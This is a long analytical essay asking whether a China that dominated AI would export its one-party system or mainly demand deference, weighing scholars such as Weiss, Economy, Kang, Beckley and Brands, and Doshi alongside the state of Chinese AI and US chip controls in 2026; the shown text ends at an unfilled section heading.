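# Would a China that dominated AI export its political system or stay focused on its region?

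## What exporting a political system means, and what China has said about it

China is a one-party state, which the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949. It is also the only country besides the United States whose companies build AI models close to the most capable in the world. If China pulled far ahead in AI, its leaders would have to decide how to use that advantage abroad. They might install governments like their own in other countries. Or they might leave other countries' political systems alone and insist only that nobody oppose them over Taiwan, Tibet or the Party's record. They might limit that demand to China's neighbours or apply it worldwide.

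The answer affects how much a Chinese lead in AI would harm people outside China, and so how much it would be worth sacrificing to prevent one. A country would have reason to accept heavy sacrifices, including the dangers of a faster and less careful race to build AI, if it expected to lose its elections and free press. It would have reason to accept fewer if it expected Beijing only to tell it which exiles its ministers may not meet.

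In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argued that a Chinese lead would let authoritarian governments set the rules for AI, and that powerful AI could let them repress people without relying on human enforcers. Anthropic is an American company that competes with Chinese AI developers and campaigns for tighter controls on selling them chips, so its essay is advocacy. It notes that Chinese technology has already helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent, which is a narrower harm than conquest. Helping an autocrat already in office also differs from turning a democracy into a one-party state, but much of the argument about China treats them as the same.

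A *hegemon* is a state strong enough to set the terms on which other states act, in one region or worldwide. A *decisive AI lead* is an advantage in AI large and lasting enough that no other state could resist its holder militarily or economically. American companies have been ahead of Chinese ones in AI for years, but that lead is not decisive, since China still defies the United States on trade, Taiwan and much else. No state has held a decisive AI lead, so the evidence about what China would do with one is indirect. It comes from what China's leaders say, what they did in the past and how they treat weaker countries now.

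### Deference, regime support and system export

*Deference* means other states keep their own political systems but avoid doing what Beijing objects to. Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist, gave an example in *Exporting Authoritarianism*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank. When the United States, Australia and several Western European countries tried to condemn China's mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the region of Xinjiang, Beijing found more than 50 governments willing to praise its human rights record instead, none of which had to change how it chose its leaders.

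*Regime support* means helping an existing foreign government stay in power, usually at its request. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, trained almost 1,000 Ugandans in electronic government and in running a "safe city" system, a network of police cameras and control rooms. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, took power in 1986, long before the cameras arrived. This is a mild example because the cameras also help catch thieves, but a government worried about protests can use them to see who attended.

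*System export* means deliberately installing or requiring one-party rule, or something close to it, in another country. The Soviet Union did this in Eastern Europe after 1945. With Soviet troops present, communist parties in Poland, Hungary and elsewhere rigged elections and absorbed or banned their rivals. When Hungary tried to break away in 1956, the Soviet army used tanks to put down the attempt.

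One test is whether the country would have had that kind of government without the foreign power. Hungary probably would not have, while Uganda already had one. The test is harder to apply when an elected president buys surveillance equipment, uses it against the opposition and eventually rules without any opposition. Enough regime support could therefore produce a one-party state even if nobody in Beijing had planned it.

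The word "export" obscures these differences. On the podcast, Economy said that China exports its model and Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, said that it does not, but they described much the same conduct. Economy meant that China exports "elements" of its system, for example by training foreign officials to write restrictive internet laws, and she expressly excluded the Communist Party itself. Weiss saw foreign governments copying what they admired and Chinese companies selling equipment for profit. Neither described system export as defined here. They also disagree about Beijing's motives, which better definitions will not settle. The methods do not reveal the aim either, because the United States, as Economy pointed out, also trains foreign officials and advises on their laws.

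### How the Party-state works

China has a constitution, a parliament, a cabinet and courts, but the Party stands above all of them and picks the people who run them. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, called the Party "the highest force for political leadership" in his October 2017 report to the Party's congress, *Secure a Decisive Victory in Building a Moderately Prosperous Society*. The army belongs to the Party, whose Central Military Commission commands it, and Xi called in the same report for forces that "obey the Party's command". Party committees supervise judges, prosecutors and police. A Chinese court may decide an ordinary contract dispute on its merits, but in January 2017 the country's chief justice told judges to resist the idea of judicial independence. The Party's propaganda department instructs editors, and censors remove unwanted material that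 still appears online. The Party also appoints the heads of the largest state-owned companies and keeps branches inside private ones. Private owners run their firms and keep their profits unless they come into conflict with the leadership. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators in October 2020, and within two weeks the authorities had halted the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant Group.

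Economy calls the whole system authoritarian capitalism. Its parts are easier to export than the whole. A foreign government can buy surveillance cameras within a year and copy an internet law even faster, but it cannot buy a disciplined party of about 100 million members, built up over a century, with branches in villages, regiments and company offices. Exporting the full system would therefore require a local party able to rule, or an occupying force in its place, which would demand far more of Beijing than a sale or a training course.

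### From exporting revolution to non-interference

The Party is itself the result of a political export. Agents of the Communist International, the Soviet-led body for spreading revolution, helped found it in 1921, and Xi still credits Russia's October Revolution with bringing Marxism-Leninism to China.

Under Mao Zedong, who led the country from 1949 until his death in 1976, China tried in turn to spread communism abroad. It armed, trained or funded communist movements across South-East Asia and guerrilla groups as far away as southern Africa. At the same time, it professed non-interference in other countries' internal affairs, one of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence that it had agreed with India in 1954. Burma endorsed the principles the same year. In January 1968 Burmese communists crossed into Burma from China with Chinese weapons and Chinese volunteers, and they held territory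 along the border for two decades. Beijing reconciled this with the Five Principles by treating the Chinese Party's help for the Burmese party as separate from relations between the two governments, in which it said it did not interfere.

The insurgencies that China backed in South-East Asia took power only in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Deng Xiaoping, who became China's dominant leader at the end of 1978, wound the policy down because it got in the way of trade, investment and neighbouring governments' help against the Soviet Union and Vietnam. When Deng visited Singapore in November 1978, its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, told him that the region feared China partly because of the revolutionary radio stations broadcasting from Chinese soil. The station aimed at Malaysia and Singapore closed in 1981, and aid to the Thai and Burmese communists shrank over the same period. The one large exception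 was the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists whom Vietnam had driven from power in 1979. China kept arming them for another decade, by then to weaken Vietnam rather than to spread communism.

China has tried repeatedly to export its system, though its diplomats like to imply that it never has. The Party backed revolution abroad when the country was poor and stopped as growth began, so a stronger China will not necessarily try harder to spread its system. Between Mao and Deng, the leadership changed its view of what China needed from abroad. The Burmese case also shows that a declared principle may do little to constrain Beijing, which kept its formal commitment to non-interference throughout.

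### The two statements of 2017

Non-interference has been China's official position ever since, and Xi has repeated it. But he has also made bigger claims than Deng did for China as an example to other countries. In the October 2017 report, he said the Chinese system was "blazing a new trail for other developing countries to achieve modernization" and offered "a new option for other countries and nations" that wanted to develop faster without giving up their independence.

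Six weeks later, on 1 December, Xi spoke in Beijing to a meeting of some 300 political parties from more than 120 countries. The official English text is *Meet the People's Expectation for a Better Life* (2021). He said China did not wish to import foreign models or "export the Chinese model", and still less would it "ask other countries to copy our practices". He also promised that China would never seek hegemony or expand, however developed it became. That is the closest either speech comes to a pledge about how a much stronger China would act.

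Critics of Beijing tend to quote the October statement, and its defenders the December one. Both statements can be sincere, because other countries can decline an option that China offers. The official Belt and Road Portal's commentary on the December meeting, *China willing to share, but not to export Chinese model*, makes the same distinction. Li Cheng of the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in *China won’t import foreign models of development or export its own* that Beijing had consistently held that each country's history and culture call for their own path.

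That doctrine is useful to the Party. If every country must follow its own path, no foreigner has standing to call one-party rule in China illegitimate. China would lose that defence if it campaigned to convert other countries. The December promise therefore serves the Party's interests at home, which makes it more believable than a promise that required a sacrifice, at least for as long as foreign criticism worries Beijing.

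Its scope is narrow, though. In the same speech Xi promised to share China's experience, and said that the Party would invite 15,000 members of foreign parties to visit over the following five years. Mao's China had used such party-to-party contacts to aid insurgents, but Xi was using them for study tours and conferences, and with ruling parties as well as others. In October Xi had told Party members to oppose "all statements and actions that undermine, distort, or negate" the Party's leadership and China's socialist system. He was speaking to a domestic audience, but he did not limit the instruction to China. Taken at his word, Xi ruled out exporting China's system in these two speeches. He did not rule out supporting other regimes, or promise that foreigners could criticise the Party in peace.

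### Where China stands in AI in late 2026

When Xi made those promises, China could not have imposed its system on the world, and it still could not do so through AI. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one index, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

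China's strength is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable of these at its release, though still behind the American frontier. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which ranked third worldwide for model intelligence, the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Some analysts cited in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought Kimi K3 could cut the gap to weeks. These estimates differ partly because they come from different tests and different months, and they leave out models that laboratories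 on either side have built but not released.

By November the forecasts for Chinese AI had worsened. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and had been avoiding American export controls by renting computing power in other countries. New US rules that took effect on 19 November bar data centres outside the United States from selling Chinese clients significant computing power without a licence. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported an estimate that such centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Chips made in China cannot quickly replace that supply, because the country's top chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said that the rules set "everyone back in China", according to ABC News' *Chinese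 tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Over a longer period the curbs may instead help China by giving Beijing a stronger reason to develop its own advanced chips, according to experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

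Part of China's present standing also rests on American work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own talent, data and chips from what they derive from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, also credit real gains in efficiency. How much each contributes is uncertain, but it matters for the prospect of a Chinese lead because distillation can keep a laboratory close behind its rival, while passing that rival and getting so far ahead that nobody could resist would take advances of its own and the chips to run them on. Anthropic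 described a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese firms catch up and even overtake, but only if Washington left the gaps in its controls open. Six months after that essay appeared, Washington moved to close one of the largest gaps.

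## The argument that Beijing wants security, not converts

The case that China would leave other countries' political systems alone starts from the Party's fear of losing power at home. Jessica Chen Weiss, who disagreed with Economy about whether China exports its model, argued in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019) that Beijing's conduct abroad reflects its leaders' wish to secure their own position more than any plan to spread autocracy. Political scientists call the safety of a government's hold on power *regime security*, to distinguish it from the safety of the country. In October 2012, for example, the New York Times reported that relatives of China's premier had amassed billions of dollars. The story did not threaten China's territory, but it embarrassed the leadership, and the authorities blocked the newspaper's website within hours.

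### From fear at home to policy abroad

Most of the world's communist governments fell between 1989 and 1991. The Chinese Communist Party has worried ever since about "peaceful evolution", its name for a slow American effort to undermine one-party rule through ideas and example. *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026) quotes Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese strategist, who wrote that Chinese elites see the United States as "a sinister challenge to China's internal political security". In May 2025 the government issued its first national security white paper, which puts "political security", meaning the Party's authority and rule, at the core of national security. The fear is hard to dispute because Chinese officials have put it in writing. Scobell and He think Beijing is fairly confident about the next few years but much more worried about the longer term.

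Weiss then argues that a government with this fear wants other states to stop using democracy and human rights as grounds for judging or removing rulers. Foreign governments can accept one-party rule in China without adopting it themselves. Beijing would have to spend heavily to turn a democracy into a dictatorship, and the new government might give it nothing that the old one would have refused.

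China's votes at the United Nations fit this account better than they fit a campaign to promote autocracy. China and Russia have regularly used their Security Council vetoes to shield authoritarian governments from demands over human rights, but China has also voted several times for sanctions on Iran and North Korea. While Sudan's government was carrying out mass killings in Darfur, Beijing sold it weapons and tried to soften the sanctions. It then persuaded Khartoum to accept peacekeepers after coming under foreign pressure before the 2008 Olympics. In 2011 it voted for sanctions on the Libyan dictator Muammar al-Qaddafi and let through the resolution authorising military intervention. After that intervention ended in Qaddafi's overthrow, Beijing vetoed only those resolutions on the Syrian civil war that it thought threatened forcible regime change. It seems to care more about the precedent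 of outsiders removing a government than about the fate of any particular autocrat.

Weiss also found that Chinese aid tends to follow Beijing's political interests, whether or not the recipient is a democracy. She doubted that China could export its system even if it tried. China's growth depended on an enormous home market, abundant labour and a government committed to abandoning central planning, a combination that few poor countries can reproduce. By 2011, China spent more on internal security than on its armed forces. Xi's slogan of the "Chinese dream", a promise of national revival, offers little to anyone who is not Chinese. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2018 whose leadership would be better for the world, an average of 63% chose the United States and 19% China.

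Weiss did think China caused harm. Its success has shown other rulers that a country can grow rich without democracy, its companies have made surveillance cheaper, and the Party's pressure on Chinese communities abroad has damaged free speech in democracies. She saw these as side effects of China's pursuit of security and profit. But the side effects would grow with China's wealth and technology even if its aims never changed, and surveillance harms an opposition politician whether or not Beijing had an ideological purpose in supplying the cameras.

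Weiss's later work examines how Beijing chooses between its goals. She presented it at Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, which published an account titled *A World Safe for Autocracy*. Since the late 1970s the Party's legitimacy has rested on sovereignty, security and development, which often conflict. Beijing has held back from fully supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, despite the case for solidarity among autocracies, because it fears secondary sanctions, which would punish Chinese firms for their Russian business. On Taiwan, the public expects toughness and foreign pressure tends to backfire. China has been flexible on UN peacekeeping, which matters less at home. It works with whoever is in power, whatever their politics, and Weiss said its strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world".

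### Who is close to Beijing in South-East Asia

Sharing China's political system does not appear to make a country a more reliable friend to it. Weiss and Thomas Pepinsky, a specialist on South-East Asia, looked at the members of ASEAN, the region's association of states, and found that ideological affinity does not predict close ties to China, according to The China Project's *Avoiding ideological conflict with Beijing*, which summarises a discussion with them.

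Vietnam's communist party runs the country much as China's does, and Chinese weapons helped it win control of the whole country in 1975. Four years later China and Vietnam fought a border war, and they still contest islands in the South China Sea. Laos, also communist, is close to Beijing and heavily in debt to it. The Philippines moved towards China under Rodrigo Duterte, its elected president from 2016 to 2022, and back towards the United States under his elected successor. In January 2020 Xi paid a state visit to Myanmar, where Aung San Suu Kyi led an elected government, and Beijing later did business with the generals who overthrew that government.

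Vietnam also gives Chinese leaders a practical reason to doubt that exporting communism benefits the exporter. Another is their own Party's break with Moscow, its original sponsor. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting each other on the border.

Alignment is weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if it could choose its neighbours' governments. Hanoi keeps its distance because of Vietnamese fears, so its stance doesn't show what kind of government Beijing would prefer in Manila. Geography also complicates the picture, because the mainland states, which are closest to China, are more despotic than the maritime ones. Democracy Journal's *Southeast Asia* describes that despotism and Chinese policy as influencing each other, but concludes that even the mainland's future is not decided in Beijing, "not yet at least". Local history explains much of the difference. Thailand's army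 has been staging coups since the 1930s, and Myanmar's first took full control in 1962, when China was poor and isolated. Chinese help did not create such governments, but it may have kept them in office, which is regime support.

### Twelve thousand articles and three phrases

Weiss inferred Beijing's aims largely from its conduct. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, studied what Chinese leaders say and reached a stronger conclusion. They drew on some 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. Their main sources were the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee; *Qiushi*, the Party's policy magazine; and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They used software to track terms over time and read speeches closely for context. The article focuses on three expressions that bear on whether China means to displace the United States.

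"Struggle" (*douzheng*) has a Maoist past and sounds belligerent in translation. In their article, Kang and colleagues found that the struggle was overwhelmingly against domestic problems such as corruption, poverty and bad governance, according to a review published by Sinica, a podcast about China.

Critics of Beijing often quote the phrase "the rise of the East and the decline of the West" as a statement of ambition. In a shorter companion essay, *What China Doesn't Want*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) counted only 32 *People's Daily* articles that used the phrase, and they read it as a description of a trend. Xi used it in an internal speech in 2023 while praising China's development as an example for poorer countries, and stressed that the model could not be exported. He often follows it with the third expression that Kang and his coauthors traced, an assurance that China has no intention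 of replacing the United States.

They also analysed the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, and found that he most often paired it with ideas such as engagement, cooperation and development. A close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and in English translation, found no wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

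From this they concluded that China's aims are unambiguous, enduring and limited. They call the aims unambiguous because leaders keep naming the same *core interests*, Beijing's term for matters on which it says it will not compromise. A 2011 white paper, published before Xi took office, listed these as Party rule and political stability, sovereignty and territory, and economic development. They call the aims enduring because most predate the People's Republic. In 1895 a Qing dynasty negotiator told Japan that China could not give up Taiwan, and China's expansive claim in the South China Sea appeared on an official map in 1948, under the government that the communists overthrew.

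People who argue that China's aims are limited point to the territory it no longer claims. The Qing empire at its height covered about 13 million square kilometres, compared with China's 9.4 million today, and Beijing does not claim the lost land from Russia, Mongolia or the Central Asian states. It gave up more than 500 square kilometres to settle its border with North Korea in the 1960s, and it signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. Kang and colleagues therefore call China a *status quo power*, a state broadly content with the existing international order, and reject the common view that it is a *revisionist* power, one that wants to change that order.

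Treaties and maps are solid evidence of what territory Beijing wants, but a state can want no more territory and still insist on choosing its neighbour's government, as the Soviet Union did with Hungary in 1956. The aims described as "limited" also include unification with Taiwan, a democracy of about 23 million people. Unification on Beijing's terms would put them under the Party's authority. Beijing would not call that exporting its system, because it does not regard Taiwan as another country, but the Taiwanese would be denied a government of their own choosing, as the Hungarians were.

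Kang and colleagues base their argument about places China does not claim on the absence of stated ambitions there. Chinese leaders describe "socialism with Chinese characteristics" as particular to China and do not call on others to adopt it. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the leaders' statements would reveal such an ambition if it existed.

### Reading intentions from official speech

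The article's critics think that official texts conceal a good deal. *International Security*, the journal that had published the article, printed four letters from them in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), along with a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan. The letters came from Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House; Andrea Ghiselli with Todd Hall; Jamie Gruffydd-Jones; and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou.

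Gruffydd-Jones (2026) wrote in *Correspondence* that the data show what China says it wants, which may differ from what it actually wants. The original article had conceded that nobody can know whether the stated goals are "empty rhetoric", but argued that the Party teaches the same messages to primary-school children, so it at least wants its own people to believe them. Gruffydd-Jones thought this did not answer the objection, because a government can want its people to believe things that it does not believe itself.

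Ghiselli and Hall objected to the counting. Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for the country's name will miss much of the hostility. For example, the 2025 white paper, in a passage that Scobell and He quote, accuses "some countries" of launching tariff, trade, technology and public opinion wars against China. The phrase clearly refers to the United States, but a search for that name would miss it. The finding that Xi mostly links America with cooperation may therefore reflect Chinese diplomatic convention. A rarely used phrase can also be important, since one instruction from Xi to senior officials can matter more than many newspaper articles.

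The choice of documents also affects the conclusion. Doshi's book, introduced in Brookings' *The long game*, also relies on Party texts, including officials' memoirs and daily records, and finds in them "strategies of displacement" aimed at the United States.

Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu pointed out in Asia Times that Chinese officials do not announce that they will bully other governments, hold foreigners as political hostages or lock up huge numbers of Uyghurs, yet China does all of these things. If official texts leave out what China is already doing, they could easily leave out what it hopes to do. A reader commenting on Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending the study, added that rising powers rarely declare a wish to dominate. Imperial Japan, for example, spoke of freeing Asia from Western imperialism through a "co-prosperity sphere".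 The reader suspected that Chinese official language would look much the same whether or not Beijing wanted hegemony.

The method does better on a period whose facts historians know. In September 1965 the *People's Daily* published an essay under the name of Lin Biao, Mao's defence minister, which urged revolutionaries in Asia, Africa and Latin America to encircle the rich countries as Chinese guerrillas had encircled cities. Anyone who read the Party's newspaper could have learned that China backed revolution abroad, whatever its diplomats were saying about non-interference. A government that wants converts has to preach to them and explain to its own cadres why they should help, but it doesn't need to publicise threats against a trading partner. China's current silence about spreading one-party rule is therefore more informative than its promises never to seek hegemony. The texts are reasonably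 good evidence that China is not campaigning to export its system, but poor evidence about how much deference Beijing wants.

Pekingnology also argues that the official texts constrain China's leaders. On this argument, once the Party has taught 1.4 billion people that China is peaceful and never seeks hegemony, its leaders would suffer politically for visibly acting otherwise. But a government that controls the press can usually describe its actions as consistent with what it has taught. China called its February 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack", and Chinese strategists still repeat Mao's maxim that China will not attack unless attacked.

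Research on Chinese public opinion also points the other way. In Weiss's survey experiments, respondents disapproved when their government's action was not tough enough. Before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, Chinese social media users called for the military to shoot down her plane. Years of teaching about Taiwan do seem to constrain the leadership, but by making compromise harder. No one has shown that leaders face a comparable penalty for going too far.

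The correspondence also points out that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it has moved faster and accepted more risk as its capabilities have grown. Its clashes with neighbours show this change. Unchanged demands can become more dangerous as Beijing becomes better able to enforce them.

Analysts can also be too distrustful of official statements. An Australian commentary, Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, objected to treating military growth and authoritarian rule as proof of hostile intent. If analysts dismiss peaceful statements and treat every new warship as such proof, no evidence could show that China's aims are limited. Scobell and He recommend comparing what Beijing tells foreigners with what it tells its own officials, and they find the same priorities in both.

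### What Chinese scholars say

Chinese specialists mostly agree that their country has little wish to take over America's role. In an interview quoted by Kuo (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, Da Wei of Tsinghua University was asked about the gap in world leadership left by Donald Trump. He said "I don't think China has a very strong appetite to fill that vacuum", and added that it lacked the capability. Scobell and He report that Yan Xuetong, another prominent scholar, wrote that the Chinese military's mission "will remain one of deterrence, not expansion".

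Jie Dalei of Peking University argued in *The emerging ideological security dilemma between China and the U.S* (2020) that both countries are mainly defending their own political systems while suspecting the other of attacking them. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jie thought that ideas make this worse, because defence and attack are harder to tell apart. When Beijing praises its own system to reassure people at home, foreigners may think it is promoting that system abroad. Jie also reported finding no Chinese scholar who openly favoured an ideological rivalry with the United States.

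These scholars work at universities where the Party has final authority, and a professor who said that China sought world domination would be contradicting Xi. But scholars can still voice some ambitions for China. Liu Mingfu, a professor at China's National Defense University, wrote the bestseller *The China Dream* and told an interviewer that Beijing wanted a new order in East Asia to replace the American-led one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). If a military academic can say that in public, censorship alone probably does not explain why so few Chinese writers propose spreading one-party rule. Liu wanted China to lead its region, which is different from changing the governments in it.

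### If China were far stronger

All of this evidence comes from a period when the United States could resist China. Kang and colleagues stress that China's aims stayed the same while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, which counts against the theory that states always want more as they grow. But throughout those years China risked war with the United States over Taiwan, and its factories needed Western customers. A decisive AI lead would remove both restraints, and data from 2000 to 2023 cannot show how Beijing would behave without them. *What China Will Want* (2007) warned against simply extrapolating China's intentions from its growing power or its growing trade, because those intentions would depend on how its foreign policy ideas interacted with events.

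Some of the restraints Weiss describes are effects of weakness. A China that nobody could resist economically would not fear secondary sanctions and would need foreign goodwill less. Da Wei's remark about capability would no longer apply, leaving only his remark about appetite. Other restraints might last longer. A communist government installed in a neighbouring country could still turn on its sponsor, as Vietnam's did on China. The doctrine that every country has its own path would still shield the Party from foreign criticism, though the Party would need this protection less once criticism carried no threat.

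Beijing could also do more abroad without giving up the doctrine. In *The Ideology Trap*, Jo and Weiss (2026) distinguish between whether a state thinks its ideology applies to everyone and how widely it promotes that ideology. They compare the Soviet Union under Stalin and Brezhnev with China under Deng and Xi, and argue that states can change strategy while keeping the same underlying commitments. They want to show that today's China is unlike the Soviet Union, but their reasoning also allows for a stronger China that still calls its system unique while promoting parts of it much more widely. Jie thought ideological humility came more easily to China than to the United States, but expected that it "might be more of a challenge" as Chinese power grew.

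Much would depend on whether success made the Party feel more secure. If it interferes abroad because it fears Washington, overtaking Washington should weaken that motive. But Scobell and He say China's rulers most fear the anger of their own people, and an AI lead over the United States would not by itself remove that fear. Leaders who still feared their own citizens would still care what those citizens heard from exiles in Toronto or newspapers in Tokyo, and would have far more power to silence both. It is therefore reasonable to expect Beijing to demand deference more widely. The record since Mao gives much less reason to expect it to install one-party governments outside the territory it claims, unless its leaders came to see a neighbour's democracy as a danger to the Party.

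## The argument that the Party's security requires changing other countries

The Party's fear of losing power could instead lead it to weaken democracy in other countries. If free elections and a free press abroad lead Chinese citizens to want the same, the Party will remain in danger even after foreign governments stop criticising it. Beckley and Brands (2022) make this argument in *China's Threat to Global Democracy*. They agree with Weiss that China's leaders feel insecure, but disagree with her about what would make those leaders feel safe.

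### From insecurity to "democracy prevention"

Beckley and Brands argue that an autocracy never has the freely given consent of its people, so its rulers cannot feel sure of their loyalty. Successful democracies make this worse by showing people an alternative. Beckley and Brands think Chinese leaders are wrong to suspect Washington of actively trying to overthrow the Party, but right to think that a world of liberal norms makes their rule precarious. Protesters in Tiananmen Square put up a statue resembling the Statue of Liberty in 1989, and protesters in Hong Kong waved American flags thirty years later.

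Revolts also spread between autocracies, as they did in Eastern Europe in 1989. The death of a Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire in late 2010 led to uprisings across the Arab world. Not long afterwards, Xi privately told Barack Obama and Joe Biden that China was a target of "color revolutions", meaning popular uprisings that he believed foreigners encouraged. On this view, helping a distant dictator survive also makes the Party safer.

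Under Xi, Chinese security policy has moved from keeping order to stopping threats before they appear. Official documents compare unrest to tumours and rival ideologies to infections, and the authorities in Xinjiang have locked up people who had done nothing violent. Beckley and Brands think Beijing now applies this logic abroad, and call the result "democracy prevention", a term from the political scientist Jason Brownlee. In their account, China supplies friendly autocrats with weapons, riot gear and loans without anti-corruption conditions. It also protects them from censure at the UN and broadcasts the failings of democracies. Xi expects that fellow autocrats will not punish China over human rights, and that Chinese people will not envy countries that look chaotic.

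The argument is strongest for Taiwan. Beckley and Brands quote two China specialists, Andrew Nathan and Andrew Scobell, who trace Beijing's problem with the island to its "simply being what it is", a prosperous Chinese society that is also a democracy. A more conciliatory Taiwan would not remove that problem. The argument applies similarly to Hong Kong, where, after the 2019 protests, Beijing imposed a national security law and rewrote the election rules so that only approved "patriots" could stand.

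But China rules Hong Kong and claims Taiwan, and most people in both places share a culture with people on the mainland. Someone in Shanghai can picture living under Taiwan's system much more easily than under Botswana's. The threat that a democracy's example poses to the Party should therefore shrink with cultural distance, and what Beijing does to Hong Kong is a poor guide to how it would treat democracies in general.

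Beckley and Brands also have better evidence about China's methods than about its motives. They state that Xi sees rolling back democracy overseas as part of securing his rule at home, but they don't quote him saying so. Some of their examples are punishments for criticism. China put steep tariffs on Australian goods after Canberra called for an international inquiry into the origins of covid, and it demanded that the government quieten "unfriendly" voices. Australia could have complied and still held elections, although its people would have had less freedom of speech.

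### Doshi and the displacement of American power

Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* attributes China's ambitions more to rivalry with the United States than to fear of revolution. In the introduction, which Brookings published in 2021, Doshi argues that a hegemon controls other states through force, inducements and legitimacy, meaning their belief that it has a right to lead. He says a rising power first weakens the hegemon's control over it, which he calls "blunting". The rising power then builds its own control over its neighbours, and finally tries to do both worldwide.

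Doshi dates the blunting phase from 1989 to 2008. The Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse had convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was their main threat. China put off buying aircraft carriers and spent the money on mines, missiles and submarines that could keep American ships away. It joined Asian regional organisations partly to stall them. The 2008 financial crisis then made the United States look weaker, and China began building carriers and founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. After Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump in 2016, Beijing extended the effort worldwide.

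In Asia, a completed Chinese order might mean no American forces in Japan or Korea, unification with Taiwan and deference from the neighbours. Further away, Doshi expects "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world, with Beijing promoting autocratic norms in international institutions. He thinks this order would reward well-connected elites, often at the expense of voters. *The China Model* (2020), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly forecasts a hierarchy in which other countries acquiesce to Beijing's wishes and acknowledge its place at the top. Neither forecast requires Japan or Indonesia to abolish elections. Doshi says clearly that China's ambitions are global, but he mostly predicts that other countries will defer to Beijing.

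Doshi acknowledges that observers can easily see a plan in unrelated events. He discusses Eyre Crowe, a British diplomat who asked in 1907 whether Germany was seeking hegemony or merely blundering, and cautiously concluded that it was seeking hegemony. Historians still disagree about whether Crowe was right. To improve on Crowe, Doshi looks for evidence of a strategy in authoritative Party texts, in institutions able to carry it out, and in China's conduct.

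That method can detect an effort to displace the United States, but it is much less useful for determining what China wants from other countries' political systems. A democratic China might also want American warships to leave its coast. Beckley and Brands concede that a strong, proud China could cause problems for Washington even if it had a liberal government.

### Economy's case that China exports its model

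Elizabeth Economy comes closest to saying that Beijing wants other countries to copy it. *Exporting the China Model* (Economy 2020), her testimony to the same commission, gives four reasons why it would. Countries that share China's norms support it at the UN. Belt and Road projects, the infrastructure that China finances abroad, are easier to build where local rules resemble China's. Chinese companies make money from construction and from selling surveillance equipment. And when foreigners follow China's example, the Party can tell its own people that the world respects their system. Economy described Beijing's motives as both defensive and offensive.

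China can get most of these benefits without other countries copying its political system. It can win UN votes with loans, and it sells cameras to democracies. Only the fourth benefit depends on imitation, and the Party can get some of that benefit from foreign leaders' praise.

Unlike Xi's defenders, Economy argues in *Yes, Virginia, China Is Exporting Its Model* that his 2017 promise not to export the Chinese model was a temporary retreat after foreign criticism. She points to later speeches, including one in December 2018 where Xi said China's experience had shown "bright prospects" for most developing countries. But Xi returned to the promise in March 2023, when he told a meeting of foreign political parties that countries should not impose "their own values or models on others".

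Economy's clearest evidence comes from American basketball. In October 2019, the general manager of the Houston Rockets tweeted in support of the Hong Kong protesters. Chinese state television stopped showing the league's games and declared that remarks challenging "national sovereignty and social stability" fell outside freedom of speech. She concluded that China was claiming the right to apply its domestic speech rules to people abroad. Deferring to China in this way would not require other countries to adopt one-party rule, but the demand is very broad. Beijing's claims to Taiwan and Tibet concern specific territories, while almost any criticism of the Party could count as a challenge to social stability.

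Economy's later essay, *China's Assertive Authoritarianism*, also describes where China has failed. Beijing wanted 1,000 Confucius Institutes, its centres for teaching Chinese language and culture, by 2020 and got only slightly more than half. Economic pressure has often changed what multinational companies say about Taiwan but has worked less well on governments.

### Autocracy as a by-product

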